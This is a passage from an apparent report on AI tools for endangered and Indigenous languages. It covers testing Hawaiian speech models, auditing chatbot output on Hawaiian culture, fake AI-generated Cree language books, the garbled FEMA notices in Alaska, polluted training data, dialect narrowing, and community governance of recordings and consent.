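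| Check | Test recordings | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glottal stops and long vowels | 60 sentences with words such as *pau* (finished) and *pāʻū* (skirt) | 57 of these words right | Block release |
| Niʻihau pronunciation | 60 clips from six Niʻihau speakers | 57 right | Block release |
| Changes of speaker | 10 minutes of radio interviews | Nobody's turn missing | Block release |
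| Invented words | 10 minutes of surf, music and silence | No text | Block release |
| Dates and prices | 20 spoken examples | 15 in the agreed format | Release, and list the fault |
| Word error rate | 1 hour from people who are not in the training data | No higher than the last version | Discuss |

A block on release stands even if the word error rate is good. The school should agree on the pass marks before anyone sees the results, because people are tempted to lower a mark that a nearly finished product has just missed. It should also name the people who may lift a block and have them write down why they did so.

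Niʻihau speakers should decide which spellings count as correct in their row. Te Hiku's rule is to use the standard spelling however a word is pronounced, but some people from Niʻihau write *t* and may not want software to correct them.

With only 60 clips, a model that gets 57 right could still fail on as many as 14% of such words in the long run, so the test will catch a model that fails badly on a dialect but not one that has become slightly worse. The school can learn more from the same clips by listing those that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. It should repeat the whole test for each version, since Te Hiku's *wh* fault appeared while the team was fixing something else. It should also keep the test recordings out of the training data, or the model may pass only because it has learned those clips.

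If a language has only three fluent speakers, the tool may have been trained on all of their voices, leaving no new voice to test it on. The language office can still test it on new sentences recorded by the same speakers, but should expect the tool to do worse with anyone else.

### The Hawaiʻi audit study

A lesson written by a chatbot can be harder to check than a caption, which reviewers can compare with what the speaker said. The lesson may have no source to compare it with, and its faults may have little to do with spelling.

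In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 22 public school educators on Oʻahu what an audit of such material should look for. They held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 at two elementary schools, one with a Hawaiian immersion program. All but one of the educators had used AI, and 15 had used it in their teaching.

The researchers showed them real output from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini: a maths problem about picking pineapples, a conversation with a simulated Captain Cook, and pictures of a Hawaiian classroom and an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Participants in two workshops then sketched as many ideas for auditing tools as they could, and those in the other two worked some of the ideas into storyboards. Zhao and colleagues sorted the educators' concerns about culture into five kinds:

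| Concern | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong information | ChatGPT mixed up two *moʻolelo* (traditional stories) about Māui, one about finding the islands and one about the sun |
| Shallow references | Pineapples kept appearing, though they "don't represent us at all" and recall the plantations of the colonial period |
| One-sided history | Accounts took the US government's side and left out Queen Liliʻuokalani's |
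| Too little variety | Every child in the classroom pictures looked Polynesian |
| A living culture shown as past | A modern classroom looked like one from the 1980s |

Standard scores would miss most of these faults. The mixed-up Māui story could be in perfect English, and a translation score such as chrF needs a correct version to compare it with. Participants also noticed missing *ʻokina*. Scoring software often strips punctuation before comparing two texts, so if someone has typed the *ʻokina* as an apostrophe, the software may remove it from both and find no error. Zhao and colleagues did not run standard tests on the same output, so this is an inference from how the scores work. They also did not measure how common each fault was. They chose their examples partly to provoke discussion, and the models are now old.

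The participants did not all see the same faults. Most found the pineapple problem offensive, but some in one workshop did not think it was biased. People in that workshop had also never heard of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved stamp, so they could hardly judge a picture of one. A Native Hawaiian participant in another workshop predicted that new teachers from the mainland "would just use it without thinking twice". The workshop that didn't recognize the stamp needed someone who had carved one, and adding more reviewers without that experience would not have helped.

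Some material has no single right answer to check against. Participants explained that a proverb can have different readings, and that they would decide whether to trust a reading by asking who wrote it and who that person's *kumu*, or teacher, was. They wanted a tool that would trace this line of teachers, which ordinary citations do not show. Others asked for a display of whose perspectives an answer included and left out, or for a bright warning that pupils could not overlook.

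From these ideas, Zhao and colleagues designed a browser extension with a shared database of reported faults. Newcomers could look up earlier reports, and an experienced member of the community would review anything they were unsure about. The extension is only a design, and nobody has shown that it catches more errors than a careful teacher does. The workshop groups disagreed about who should run such a system. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. A school could start now by keeping its own list of faults in a spreadsheet and having one respected Hawaiian teacher review it each month.

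### Language books by invented authors

Sellers of false material skip these checks. Amazon listed several books by "Thomas Bear", supposedly a distinguished expert on Plains Cree, for about 45 to 65 Canadian dollars. For APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, the Cree instructor Kevin Lewis looked at sample text from one of them, *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives*, and sensed within seconds that something was wrong. The book translated *nikan*, "in the front", as "all", and other words were unrecognizable. Lewis added that Cree doesn't fully have adjectives, which made the book's subject doubtful. He had never heard of Bear, which is unusual because most Cree instructors know each other. Nobody had registered the book's ISBN.

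In *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence* (2024), the linguist Antti Arppe checked sample Plains Cree entries from these books and found that five of eight verbs and three of seven nouns were entirely wrong. One entry gave *niteh*, "my heart", as the verb "want", and another gave *amisk*, "beaver", as "time". A beginner would have no way to tell these errors from *nâpêw*, "man", which was correct.

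Three AI detectors rated the introduction to the adjectives book as 100% machine-written, but such detectors are unreliable. Arppe's experiment is better evidence. He asked the free version of ChatGPT for common Cree words with example sentences and got similar nonsense. In one answer *mīcisow* meant "to eat", which is about right, and in another it meant "good". This shows that anyone could have produced the books quickly without knowing any Cree, though it doesn't prove how the seller made them.

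The same template was used for other languages. Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* quotes a warning that the author's name and community change with the language, and lists Ojibwe, Inuktitut and Yurok versions. In December 2024 the Montreal Gazette reported on AI-generated Abenaki books. According to Smithsonian magazine, the books contained wrong translations and words that were not Abenaki, and members of the Abenaki First Nation found them demeaning to people trying to learn the language.

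Amazon requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text, but the rule does little to stop someone willing to invent an author. Complaints have also had limited success. After APTN News contacted the company, it removed the adjectives book and several others, but a handful of similar titles stayed on sale. The Ojibwe series, by "Noah Whitecloud", became unavailable after an outcry on social media but then came back under new listings. CBC News' *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (March 2026) reported that AI-generated dictionaries, histories and elders' teachings were still circulating.

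Arppe proposed that linguists systematically document the errors in several languages and try to get everything from the same source taken down together. This makes more sense than reporting one title at a time, since the seller can replace a title faster than a linguist can review it. It still takes time that experts would rather spend on real dictionaries. A language program can protect its own students with less effort by publishing a list of books its teachers recommend.

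### The Alaska disaster notices

In their June 2026 guidance, Pine and the two organizations give garbled emergency notices in Alaska Native languages as an example of AI's harms. They describe the notices as "believed to be AI-translated", but that claim does not appear in the reporting they cite.

After Typhoon Merbok hit western Alaska in September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a California company, Accent on Languages, to translate information about disaster aid into Yugtun (Central Yup'ik) and Iñupiaq. About 10,000 people in the region learn Yugtun before English. *Lost in translation* (2023), by the local public radio station KYUK, reported that the station's own translator, Julia Jimmie, could not make sense of the Yugtun. In one notice, the Yugtun for "State News Desk" meant "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain". A brochure meant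 to be in Iñupiaq used the characters of Inuktitut, a language of eastern Canada, and two Inuktitut speakers could not understand it either.

The linguist Gary Holton recognized that the Yugtun phrases came from a collection of folklore from the Russian Far East, published in the Soviet Union in the 1940s. He told High Country News that it took him less than 30 seconds to see that someone had copied from the book. He thought that person had put words from it in random order (Fortune, 2023).

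Nobody has established that AI was involved. The company's chief executive, Caroline Lee, would not explain the errors. Someone could have pasted the phrases in by hand or with a very simple program. ChatGPT could not have caused the errors, because people at a convention in Alaska had the faulty Iñupiaq text in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Other software might have been involved, but copying from a book explains the Yugtun notices without it. The case is better evidence of the risk of buying translations that nobody in the office can read. A FEMA spokesman thought the Iñupiaq looked strange when it arrived, but the agency still sent material to radio stations and newspapers.

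The remedies went further than those for the books. FEMA took the documents off its website, hired an Alaska-based company and ended its contract with Lee's company. Lee told High Country News that her company had refunded the $3,385.13 it had billed for the two languages and would require translators to sign affidavits. The Department of Homeland Security opened a civil rights investigation. KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation after ‘unintelligible’ disaster relief application information* (2023) reports that the investigation would look for systemic problems in FEMA's work with Alaska Native communities. FEMA now says that it uses only Alaska-based vendors for these languages and has someone else check every translation.

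A second check by a fluent reader would have stopped the Merbok notices, whatever produced them, but checking doesn't settle what happens to the translators' work. When Typhoon Halong struck in October 2025, Prisma International, a company that combines AI with human translators, advertised for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq speakers. FEMA would not say whether it planned to use the company in Alaska, and it did not directly answer High Country News when asked whether it has rules on AI or on Indigenous data. In *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages* (Smiley, 2025), the reporter Annie Rosenthal separates concern about whether the translations are accurate from concern about who controls what the translators contribute.

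### Machine-translated Wikipedias

Anyone can add pages to most editions of Wikipedia, even without speaking the language, and translation software has made this much easier. In September 2025 Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

That month, Wikimedia's language committee decided to close the Greenlandic edition. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, and it is an official language. But according to the committee's statement, copied in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Much of the nonsense came from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, from tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator, who had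 studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete this text.

The committee concluded that the site risked harming the language, and people in Greenland seemed to dislike it. The committee moved what remained to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions. Even when the language is an official one, readers lose little from closing an encyclopedia if most of its pages make no sense. Greenlanders who want an encyclopedia can start again in the Incubator, though they will have to sort the usable pages from the rest.

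The English edition has instead barred editors since March 2026 from using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to tidy their own prose or translate from other editions. A small edition could adopt the same rule but have nobody to enforce it, whereas the English edition can rely on thousands of people who read the language.

### How false text reaches the next model

Developers of language models collect enormous amounts of text from the web. They use software to guess the language of each page and discard what looks like rubbish, then train on the rest. Wikipedia is especially attractive because it is free, easy to download in bulk and fairly reliable in English.

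Sorting text by language works badly for small languages. A program that identifies Cree by its typical letters and endings will accept strings that merely look like Cree, and few developers employ anyone who could notice the mistake. In 2022 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues published a check of samples from 205 web collections, each supposedly in one language. At least 15 contained no usable text. Many of those failures had causes other than machine-made text, such as pages in the wrong language, but the same weak filtering lets machine-made text through. In 2024 Brian Thompson and colleagues found that apparent machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in languages that have little text online.

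If someone put ten false chatbot-written books of 50,000 words each online, those 500,000 words would do far more damage in a language with little genuine text than in one with plenty.

| | Small language | Large language |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine words online | 1 million | 10 billion |
| False words added | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| False share of the total | 33% | 0.005% |

Errors can make up a much larger share of the examples of a particular word. If a verb form occurs four times in genuine text and the books contain a wrong form 20 times, a model trained on both will probably produce the wrong one more often. Developers also tend to repeat text from small languages during training so that English does not dominate. This helps when the text is good, but it repeats the errors too.

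The model then gives the wrong form to learners and website owners, some of whom post it online, and it ends up in the next round of training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when models train repeatedly on earlier models' output, rare patterns disappear first. In an endangered language, those could easily include the features that no neighbouring language shares. A chatbot that searches the web can pass on an error sooner, by quoting a false page the day it appears.

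The loop may be weaker than it sounds. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, found that models degrade much less when the original human text stays in the training data. Developers also deliberately train on machine-made sentences, as Meta did for its translation models, and this can improve a model if they choose and filter the sentences well. But both experiments on repeated training started with plentiful data. In a small language, machine text can grow by a million words in a week while a few elders write a few pages. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so it is unknown how much the Cree books or the Greenlandic pages have changed any model. Books for sale are probably harder for them to collect than Wikipedia.

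### Keeping false text out

A community can keep its models' training data clean by using only approved sources. Approving sources is slower than collecting text from the web, but most endangered languages have few sources to check. CBC News reports that some First Nations are turning to AI systems that the community curates and controls. Such a system can still make mistakes, but its owners can trace a wrong word to its source document and correct it there.

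False material is harder to correct in other people's models. Taking a page down does not remove it from datasets that developers have already downloaded, and the Greenlandic articles will remain in old copies of Wikipedia for years. A language office can send the maintainers of a public dataset a list of false pages and ask them to leave these out of the next version. It should give examples of the errors, as Arppe did, because the maintainers usually can't read the language. A company that has finished training a model has less reason to act until it trains another.

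Publishing more genuine text would dilute the false text, and some communities with plenty of everyday writing may choose to do this, but it would also give companies the material that many communities are trying to protect. An office could instead offer to test a company's model against a private set of sentences, for a fee, and report which kinds of mistakes it makes. The company would learn, for example, that its model gets Cree verbs wrong, but would have to negotiate for the correct forms.

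## Serving a community whose language and traditions change

Even a list of correct Cree verbs eventually goes out of date. Speakers borrow words, drop endings and change their songs, but a tool trained on older material keeps teaching the older versions. A language office has to decide whether its tools should follow speech as it changes, keep to an older standard, or offer both.

### How a tool fixes one form

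Old material dominates many collections, and collectors often chose it because it looked traditional. Around 1910, Edward Curtis photographed two Piegan men in a lodge on the northern Plains with a clock between them, then removed the clock from the version he published. An image generator trained on such photographs would also tend to leave out objects like the clock.

Text can be similarly skewed. Global Voices' *Indigenous digital activists in Mexico assert their self-determination* (2025) describes a forum in Mexico City where 47 activists, speaking more than 20 Indigenous languages, discussed AI without trying to agree on a common position. One of them, Verónica Aguilar, expected AI to draw on the "very folkloric" material of the last century, which portrays Indigenous people as all good and living in the countryside. She thought the output might use the language well but would express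 the wrong values.

A collection may also contain the speech of very few people. Taguchi and colleagues explain that one man supplied most of the Ikema recordings, and that he usually talked on a set topic or from a script he had read beforehand. A learning app built from these recordings would mostly teach one man's prepared speech.

The software can then narrow the range further. Suppose 70% of speakers use form A of a verb ending and 30% use form B, and the training data has the same proportions. With no other clue, a model will give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. If the developer has set the software to choose the most likely form, it will produce A every time.

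Now suppose that learners get some of their examples from the tool and the rest from the group before them, and use each form as often as they heard it. If *t* is the share of examples that come from the tool, the share of B after *n* groups of learners is 30% × (1 − *t*)ⁿ:

| Who is speaking | B's share if 20% of examples come from the tool | If 50% do | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speakers | 30% | 30% | 30% |
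| First group of learners | 24% | 15% | 6% |
| Second group | 19.2% | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| Third group | 15.4% | 3.8% | 0.2% |

Real learners copy proportions less neatly than the table assumes. In experiments published in 2005, Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport taught people an invented language in which a small grammatical word appeared unpredictably. Adults used the word about as inconsistently as they had heard it, while children tended to settle on one regular pattern. Children might therefore lose form B sooner than the table shows. But people often keep a minority form because it shows where they come from, and the table doesn't include that effect.

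In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) describes how systems translating the English word "president" into French produced the masculine *président* disproportionately often. After repeated rounds of training, the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished from their output. Vanmassenhove accepts that printing and spell-checkers also favoured some forms over others, and that human learners naturally look for regular patterns. She thinks generative models are more disruptive because they write the text themselves.

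Some evidence suggests that people's own expression narrows too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research in which writers given ideas by a language model produced stories that readers rated as more creative, but that were more similar to one another. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which models favour common patterns that users then adopt. But this research mostly concerns widely used languages, and often ideas rather than grammar, so it is only indirect evidence about endangered languages.

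The effect probably depends on how much of the language a learner hears from other sources. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) examines the German dialects of South Tyrol in northern Italy, whose speakers generally know Standard German and will probably use it with AI tools. The paper describes any danger to the dialects as remote at present but does not rule it out. In the table, a child who hears the dialect at home all day belongs well to the left, while a learner whose family doesn't speak the language and who practises mainly with an app belongs on the right.

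### Choosing a spelling, a voice and a word

Kurdish is a large language, with more than 35 million speakers, but its several written standards show how a technical setting can favour one community. Sorani speakers use a modified Arabic script. Kurmanji speakers use Latin letters in Turkey and Syria and Arabic script in Iraq, and Kurds in the former Soviet republics have historically used Cyrillic.

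*Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) calls competing spelling conventions "parallel standards" and notes that no institution has the authority to rank them. A program that settles disputed spellings by rule therefore favors one standard. The paper criticizes one Kurdish speech project for not naming, in either its publication or its code repository, the default that settled these disputes. An office can easily avoid this problem by recording which spelling its tool uses and who chose it.

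Ikema has no official orthography, and Taguchi and colleagues don't intend to impose the *kana* spelling that some speakers find hard to read. The dictionary's version adds signs for sounds that Japanese lacks. Fixed rules can convert it into Roman letters, so a tool could let readers choose between the two with almost no extra work.

Spelling conversions are not always reversible. Most Māori writers mark a long vowel with a line, as in *ā*, but people in Waikato often write *aa*. Software can easily turn every *ā* into *aa*, but turning every *aa* into *ā* would misspell *whakaaro* ("thought"), where the two a's belong to different parts of the word. An office should therefore keep the original spelling on file and convert only what appears on the screen.

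A uniform spelling can also hide how people talk. The Ikema ending *-tigaa*, which marks a condition, often sounds like *-tiyaa*, *-tiya* or *-taa*. The recognizer tended to transcribe the form as pronounced, and many of its apparent errors were ordinary variation of this kind. Changing every instance to *-tigaa* would make the archive easier to search, but later readers could not find out who said *-taa*. Storing a searchable spelling beside the faithful one takes very little disk space.

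Te Hiku Media chooses voices according to each tool's purpose. When a tool will serve as a model for learners, its language specialists pick native speakers whose rhythm and phrasing they think learners should aspire to. Leoni and colleagues explain that for tools that transcribe a range of voices, the team balances age and gender and includes second-language speakers and people from different tribes. This makes sense because software trained only on elders would probably transcribe beginners badly, even though elders are better models for a synthetic voice.

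Borrowed words raise the question of what counts as part of the language. Reviewers on the Hula translation project noticed a growing number of words, such as *ketolo* for a kettle and *lamepa* for a lamp, from Tok Pisin, one of Papua New Guinea's national languages. Translators also mixed Hula and Tok Pisin within sentences. Olewale and colleagues treat this as a record of how people in the village speak.

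The reviewers could have asked translators to replace *ketolo*, the borrowed word for a kettle, but a tool that doesn't recognize the word would be of little use to a village where everyone says it. English borrowed "lamp" from French without harm. The reviewers also reported that adolescents often speak Tok Pisin to one another, even though they understand their parents' Hula. This threatens Hula much more than a borrowed word does, and deleting borrowed words from a database would not change it.

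### The case for a conservative standard

Changes in an endangered language often come from the dominant one. English speakers learning Owens Valley Paiute may stop marking whether a jackrabbit is near or far, because English doesn't require it. They may also use English word order and translate English idioms word for word. No single change matters much, but each makes the language more like English, and eventually it may consist largely of English sentences with different words. A large language has millions of fluent speakers whose ordinary talk counteracts this influence, while an endangered one may have only six.

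Learners also need to talk to those six people. The Hawaiian linguist Keao NeSmith has used the term "Neo-Hawaiian" for the speech of people who learned the language mainly through formal education, and has pointed out how it differs from native speakers' Hawaiian. An app that teaches forms elders find strange makes it harder for learners to talk with the people who know the most. In many communities, elders also have recognized authority over what counts as good speech, and a developer who relies on usage statistics to decide this takes that authority away without asking.

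The Māori technologist Karaitiana Taiuru says in Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o Te Reo Māori* that some people worry AI could influence the language enough to create new dialects, "replacing traditional words and meanings". He wants children to go back to their *marae*, the communal meeting grounds, to learn their own dialects and how to speak formally.

There is also a practical reason to begin with older forms. Learners can easily pick up newer forms from friends later, but a form that disappears from both lessons and conversation is hard to bring back.

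### The case for change

Insisting on old forms can put people off speaking a language. In a 1994 article on purism in language revival, the linguist Nancy Dorian argued that conservative attitudes to borrowing and grammatical change often hinder revival. In Mexico, for example, older Nahuatl speakers' unrealistic standards could discourage younger speakers. She thought that compromise over a language's structure might improve its chances of survival. Her evidence included an Irish-speaking community in Belfast, founded by parents who had learned Irish and raised their children in it. A few communities cannot prove a general rule, but they show that a language can survive a good deal of change.

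Some revived languages have almost nobody left who meets a strict native-speaker standard. The last person to grow up speaking Manx in a traditional community died in 1974. According to *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025), the number of Manx speakers grew from a few hundred in the 1960s to around 2,200, and Cornish now has about 600 active speakers. A speech recognizer that treated today's Manx as mistakes would be useless to the people who revived the language.

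*Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) describes revitalization as enabling a new generation to use a language "or a good approximation of it". Wesley Leonard, a linguist and citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, would probably object to the comparison with earlier speakers. He uses "language reclamation" for a community's effort to claim its right to speak a language and to set its own goals for doing so. On that view, the last fluent speakers are an important source, but resembling them is not the only measure of success. Miami people relearned their language from written records and have since coined words for new things, such as *kiinteelintaakani*, "computer".

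Young people also need the language for their own lives. Te Ao Māori News quotes Taiuru as saying that young people will not use Māori if it is absent from the games and social media where they spend their time. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) makes a broader argument about varieties that arose through contact with English. It argues that technology reinforces the marginalization of Indigenous people's culture and identity when it doesn't support the ways they speak now. A company that builds a tool for an ancestral language still underserves the community if its ordinary dictation software fails on the Aboriginal English people speak today.

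In these disputes, the younger speakers are sometimes the ones learning the supposedly purer word. The Māori Language Commission promoted *Kohitātea* as a name for January in place of *Hānuere*, a loanword from English, though many older native speakers had used *Hānuere* all their lives. A developer who assumed that older speakers always use the traditional vocabulary would get this case wrong.

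For most teaching tools, a reasonable compromise is to teach the form that fluent speakers recommend, accept any other form that fluent speakers use, and explain the difference. New words deserve more tolerance than lost grammatical distinctions, since adding a word for "kettle" removes nothing from the language. A form that only the software produces is an error to fix, but the office should record a form that teenagers use among themselves, even if the teacher disapproves.

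### UNESCO's October session and Yásnaya Aguilar Gil's objection

UNESCO took up the same problem for living heritage as a whole. Its regional office for East Asia scheduled a session on AI and intangible cultural heritage for October 15, 2026, as part of the TechCul Dialogues. ASEF Culture360 describes the Dialogues as a series of monthly webinars on ten themes.

AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) summarizes the five questions in UNESCO's announcement. UNESCO asked how to reconcile AI documentation with the way heritage changes, how knowledge holders took part in design and governance, and which protocols guarded against appropriation or loss of context. It also asked whether the applications had contributed to revitalization and what limitations remained. UNESCO thereby recognized that documenting a practice can fix it in one form.

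AIthropology Lab points out that these questions assume somebody has already built an application. This may be partly because UNESCO had invited organizations to submit cases, and a village that considered an AI dance archive and rejected it would have had no application to present. UNESCO's New York conclusions, which AIthropology Lab also covered, addressed this better by calling for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the start of a system's design.

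Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, an Ayuujk linguist from Ayutla Mixe in Mexico, objects to treating language as culture in the narrow sense that covers dance and textiles, because a dance takes place at a particular moment, while people argue, think and dream in a language all the time. In her account, states that classify languages this way encourage storytelling apps but not systems for healthcare, justice or public administration. She uses the term "glottowashing", which she credits to a colleague, for appearing to accommodate linguistic diversity without doing so.

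Her argument also suggests why some tools freeze a language more than others. Using a language in more settings makes change unavoidable. A storytelling app can rely for years on the vocabulary of old stories, but nurses who use the language in a clinic need a word for "blood pressure" right away, and they will borrow or invent one if none exists.

In an *El País* column of October 6, Aguilar Gil wrote that in a non-capitalist world where digital technology was a collective good, nobody would even dispute including Indigenous languages in AI. As things are, she fears people will "repurpose our languages to serve as vehicles for the capitalist system". She has also questioned whether AI is worth the water, energy and minerals it consumes, and thinks communities should answer that themselves. She leaves open how to pursue an anti-capitalist revitalization without falling into a "paralysing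 purism".

The purism she has in mind is economic, but it could do as much harm as purism about loanwords. A community that waits for software free of any corporate involvement may still be waiting when its last fluent speakers die. Her warning is still useful because it applies to choosing tasks as well as suppliers. A community could reject a company's chatbot and still want a word list for hospital interpreters that it owns and can revise.

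Others in Mexico want the state to act now. In September 2026 the Mixtec engineer Moisés Hilario López addressed Mexico's Congress in his own language, tu'un savi, and proposed living digital archives and AI trained on elders' voices, as Saldaña and Méndez (2026) report in *They Want to Erase Us From the Digital Cloud*. Recordings of elders would be valuable, but if they were the only training data, the software would treat elders' Mixtec as the standard. Mixtec also has many varieties, some so different that their speakers cannot understand one another, so somebody would have to decide which elders to record.

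### Whose goals a tool should follow

In AI research, "alignment" is the problem of making a system act on people's goals, which is harder when those people disagree and later change their minds. Suppose that in 2026 the elders of a small community close an archive of 300 tapes. They forbid transcription, any use of AI, and listening by anyone outside their group. By 2046 most of the elders have died. Their grandchildren, many of whom are learning the language, want to hear the tapes and train a speech recognizer on them.

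One approach is to follow people's stated wishes and keep the archive closed because the elders said no. This protects people who can no longer object. It also gives living elders a reason to record, since few would share anything private if a later majority could publish it. But the grandchildren have stated a wish too. Always following the earliest wish would let people who have died control the archive indefinitely, while following the latest would mean the elders' decision counted for very little.

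The elders' wording may not settle the question either. If they closed the archive for fear that a company would copy it, they may not have objected to a granddaughter listening in the language office. Software cannot determine what they meant. A chatbot trained on their interviews could produce a confident-sounding answer about the tapes, but the answer would be a guess based on what they had said 20 years earlier.

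The office could instead follow a recognized body, such as a language council. A council can listen to both sides, ask the surviving elders about their reasons, and perhaps open 200 tapes of everyday conversation while keeping the other 100 closed. But the result depends on who sits on the council. If the elders chose their own successors, the grandchildren may wait another 20 years. A council that badly needs a grant requiring open data may open everything within a month. The council may also have no right to decide about a family's song or a clan's story.

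A third approach preserves the community's power to change both the decision and the body that makes it. In 2026 the elders would close the archive, but they would also write down their reasons, set a date to review the closure, and agree on how members can replace the council. This would give the grandchildren a way to bring their request.

This approach suggests an order for the work, though it does not settle whether they should open the tapes. They could first listen in the office, then transcribe offline, and then perhaps train a recognizer that stays on the office's computers. They would publish last, if at all, because nobody can reverse publication.

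An elder might reply that she wants to withhold the power to revise. If a tape contains a ceremony that only initiated people may hear, it doesn't matter how many grandchildren want to hear it. Reviewers of such a tape should consider only whether anyone has since become entitled to listen. The people with rights in a recording should also remain free to destroy it, even though that ends everyone's power to revise.

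A preference for reversible steps can also keep an archive closed because nobody revisits the decision. If the first review comes in 2046, the grandchildren may find the recordings intact but nobody left who recognizes the speakers or understands the old words. The first review should come within about five years, while some of the elders who closed the archive can still explain their reasons and change their minds.

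Preserving the power to revise seems the best default because it still gives people a way forward when a stated wish and a council's decision conflict. It cannot replace the other two approaches, because the starting rule has to come from someone's stated wishes and a recognized group has to conduct the reviews.

### Building revision into the work

Each version of a tool should have a date and a short description of its sources, such as "2026 version, trained on recordings of six speakers from two villages, made between 1968 and 1991". A learner who hears an unfamiliar word can then see that it may be old, or from another village. The Hula platform already logs who edited which data and when, so its administrators could trace how an entry changed. A dance archive can similarly name the performance each video shows and keep earlier videos alongside later ones.

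Variant forms should appear together. A Māori dictionary could list *Hānuere* and *Kohitātea* in one entry, with a recording of each and a note on who tends to use it. This work has to begin when people collect the data. Some Hula translators pointed out that the platform could let them enter more than one translation of a sentence. Without that feature, a second acceptable version may never reach the database.

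A program that generates whole sentences needs a setting for dialect. If it randomly chose form A 70% of the time and form B 30% of the time, it would preserve the overall proportions but could mix two villages' speech in one sentence. The office should label the training examples by village or dialect where speakers agree, so that a teacher can select the variety her students' families use.

Cornish revivalists have tried allowing variants within a shared standard on a larger scale. After decades of rivalry between spelling systems, they agreed on a Standard Written Form in 2008. It allows both *penn* and *pedn* for "head" because some people base their Cornish on an earlier period of the language than others do. They also planned a review, which began in 2013 and led to modest changes. Some disagreements remained, but the agreement gave schools and public bodies a spelling to use in the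 meantime.

Consent can also expire. A speaker might allow the office to use her voice in a tool for five years, after which she or someone she has named must renew the permission. If nobody does, the office should take the tool offline but keep her recordings under the existing archive terms. Otherwise, it might destroy the only copy of a story because a renewal letter got lost. Renewal takes speakers' time, but an office with 30 speakers on staggered five-year terms would need only about six renewal conversations a year.

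Scheduled reviews should test a tool on recent speech as well as on the original test recordings. The original recordings are useful for comparing versions, but they gradually stop reflecting how people talk, and a test based on them may count new words as errors. Every two or three years, the office could record an hour of new conversation and report the results separately. Reviews should also count how often the tool uses minority forms. If about 30% of speakers still use a form that the tool produces 2% of the time, the office should correct the tool to use it more often.

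Who attends the review matters as much as the usage statistics, which will not include someone who stopped using the app because it kept correcting her grandmother's pronunciation. The office should invite people like her, along with elders, teachers, teenagers and members who opposed the tool from the start. If they disagree, the office can keep two settings or, until the next review, limit the tool to uses that nobody objects to.

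Before launching a tool, an office should also agree on when to retire it, for example if nobody is left to maintain it, the speaker withdraws permission, or learners begin to copy its mistakes. A tool can also become unnecessary. Lee Palamo, a designer of Ngāti Awa descent, is building Oriwa, a conversational AI for learners. She began with her own iwi and hopes to adapt the design for other dialects. She told Te Ao Māori News she hopes that in 50 years everyone will be fluent and nobody will need such tools.

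To retire a tool, the office should warn its users, export their corrections and any new recordings to ordinary text and audio files, and then switch off the service. It can delete the model or keep a sealed copy with a note on its faults, depending on what the speakers agreed to. The tool's web page should stay up with an explanation and the name of someone to contact, so a teacher who follows an old link from a lesson plan can ask where the recordings went.
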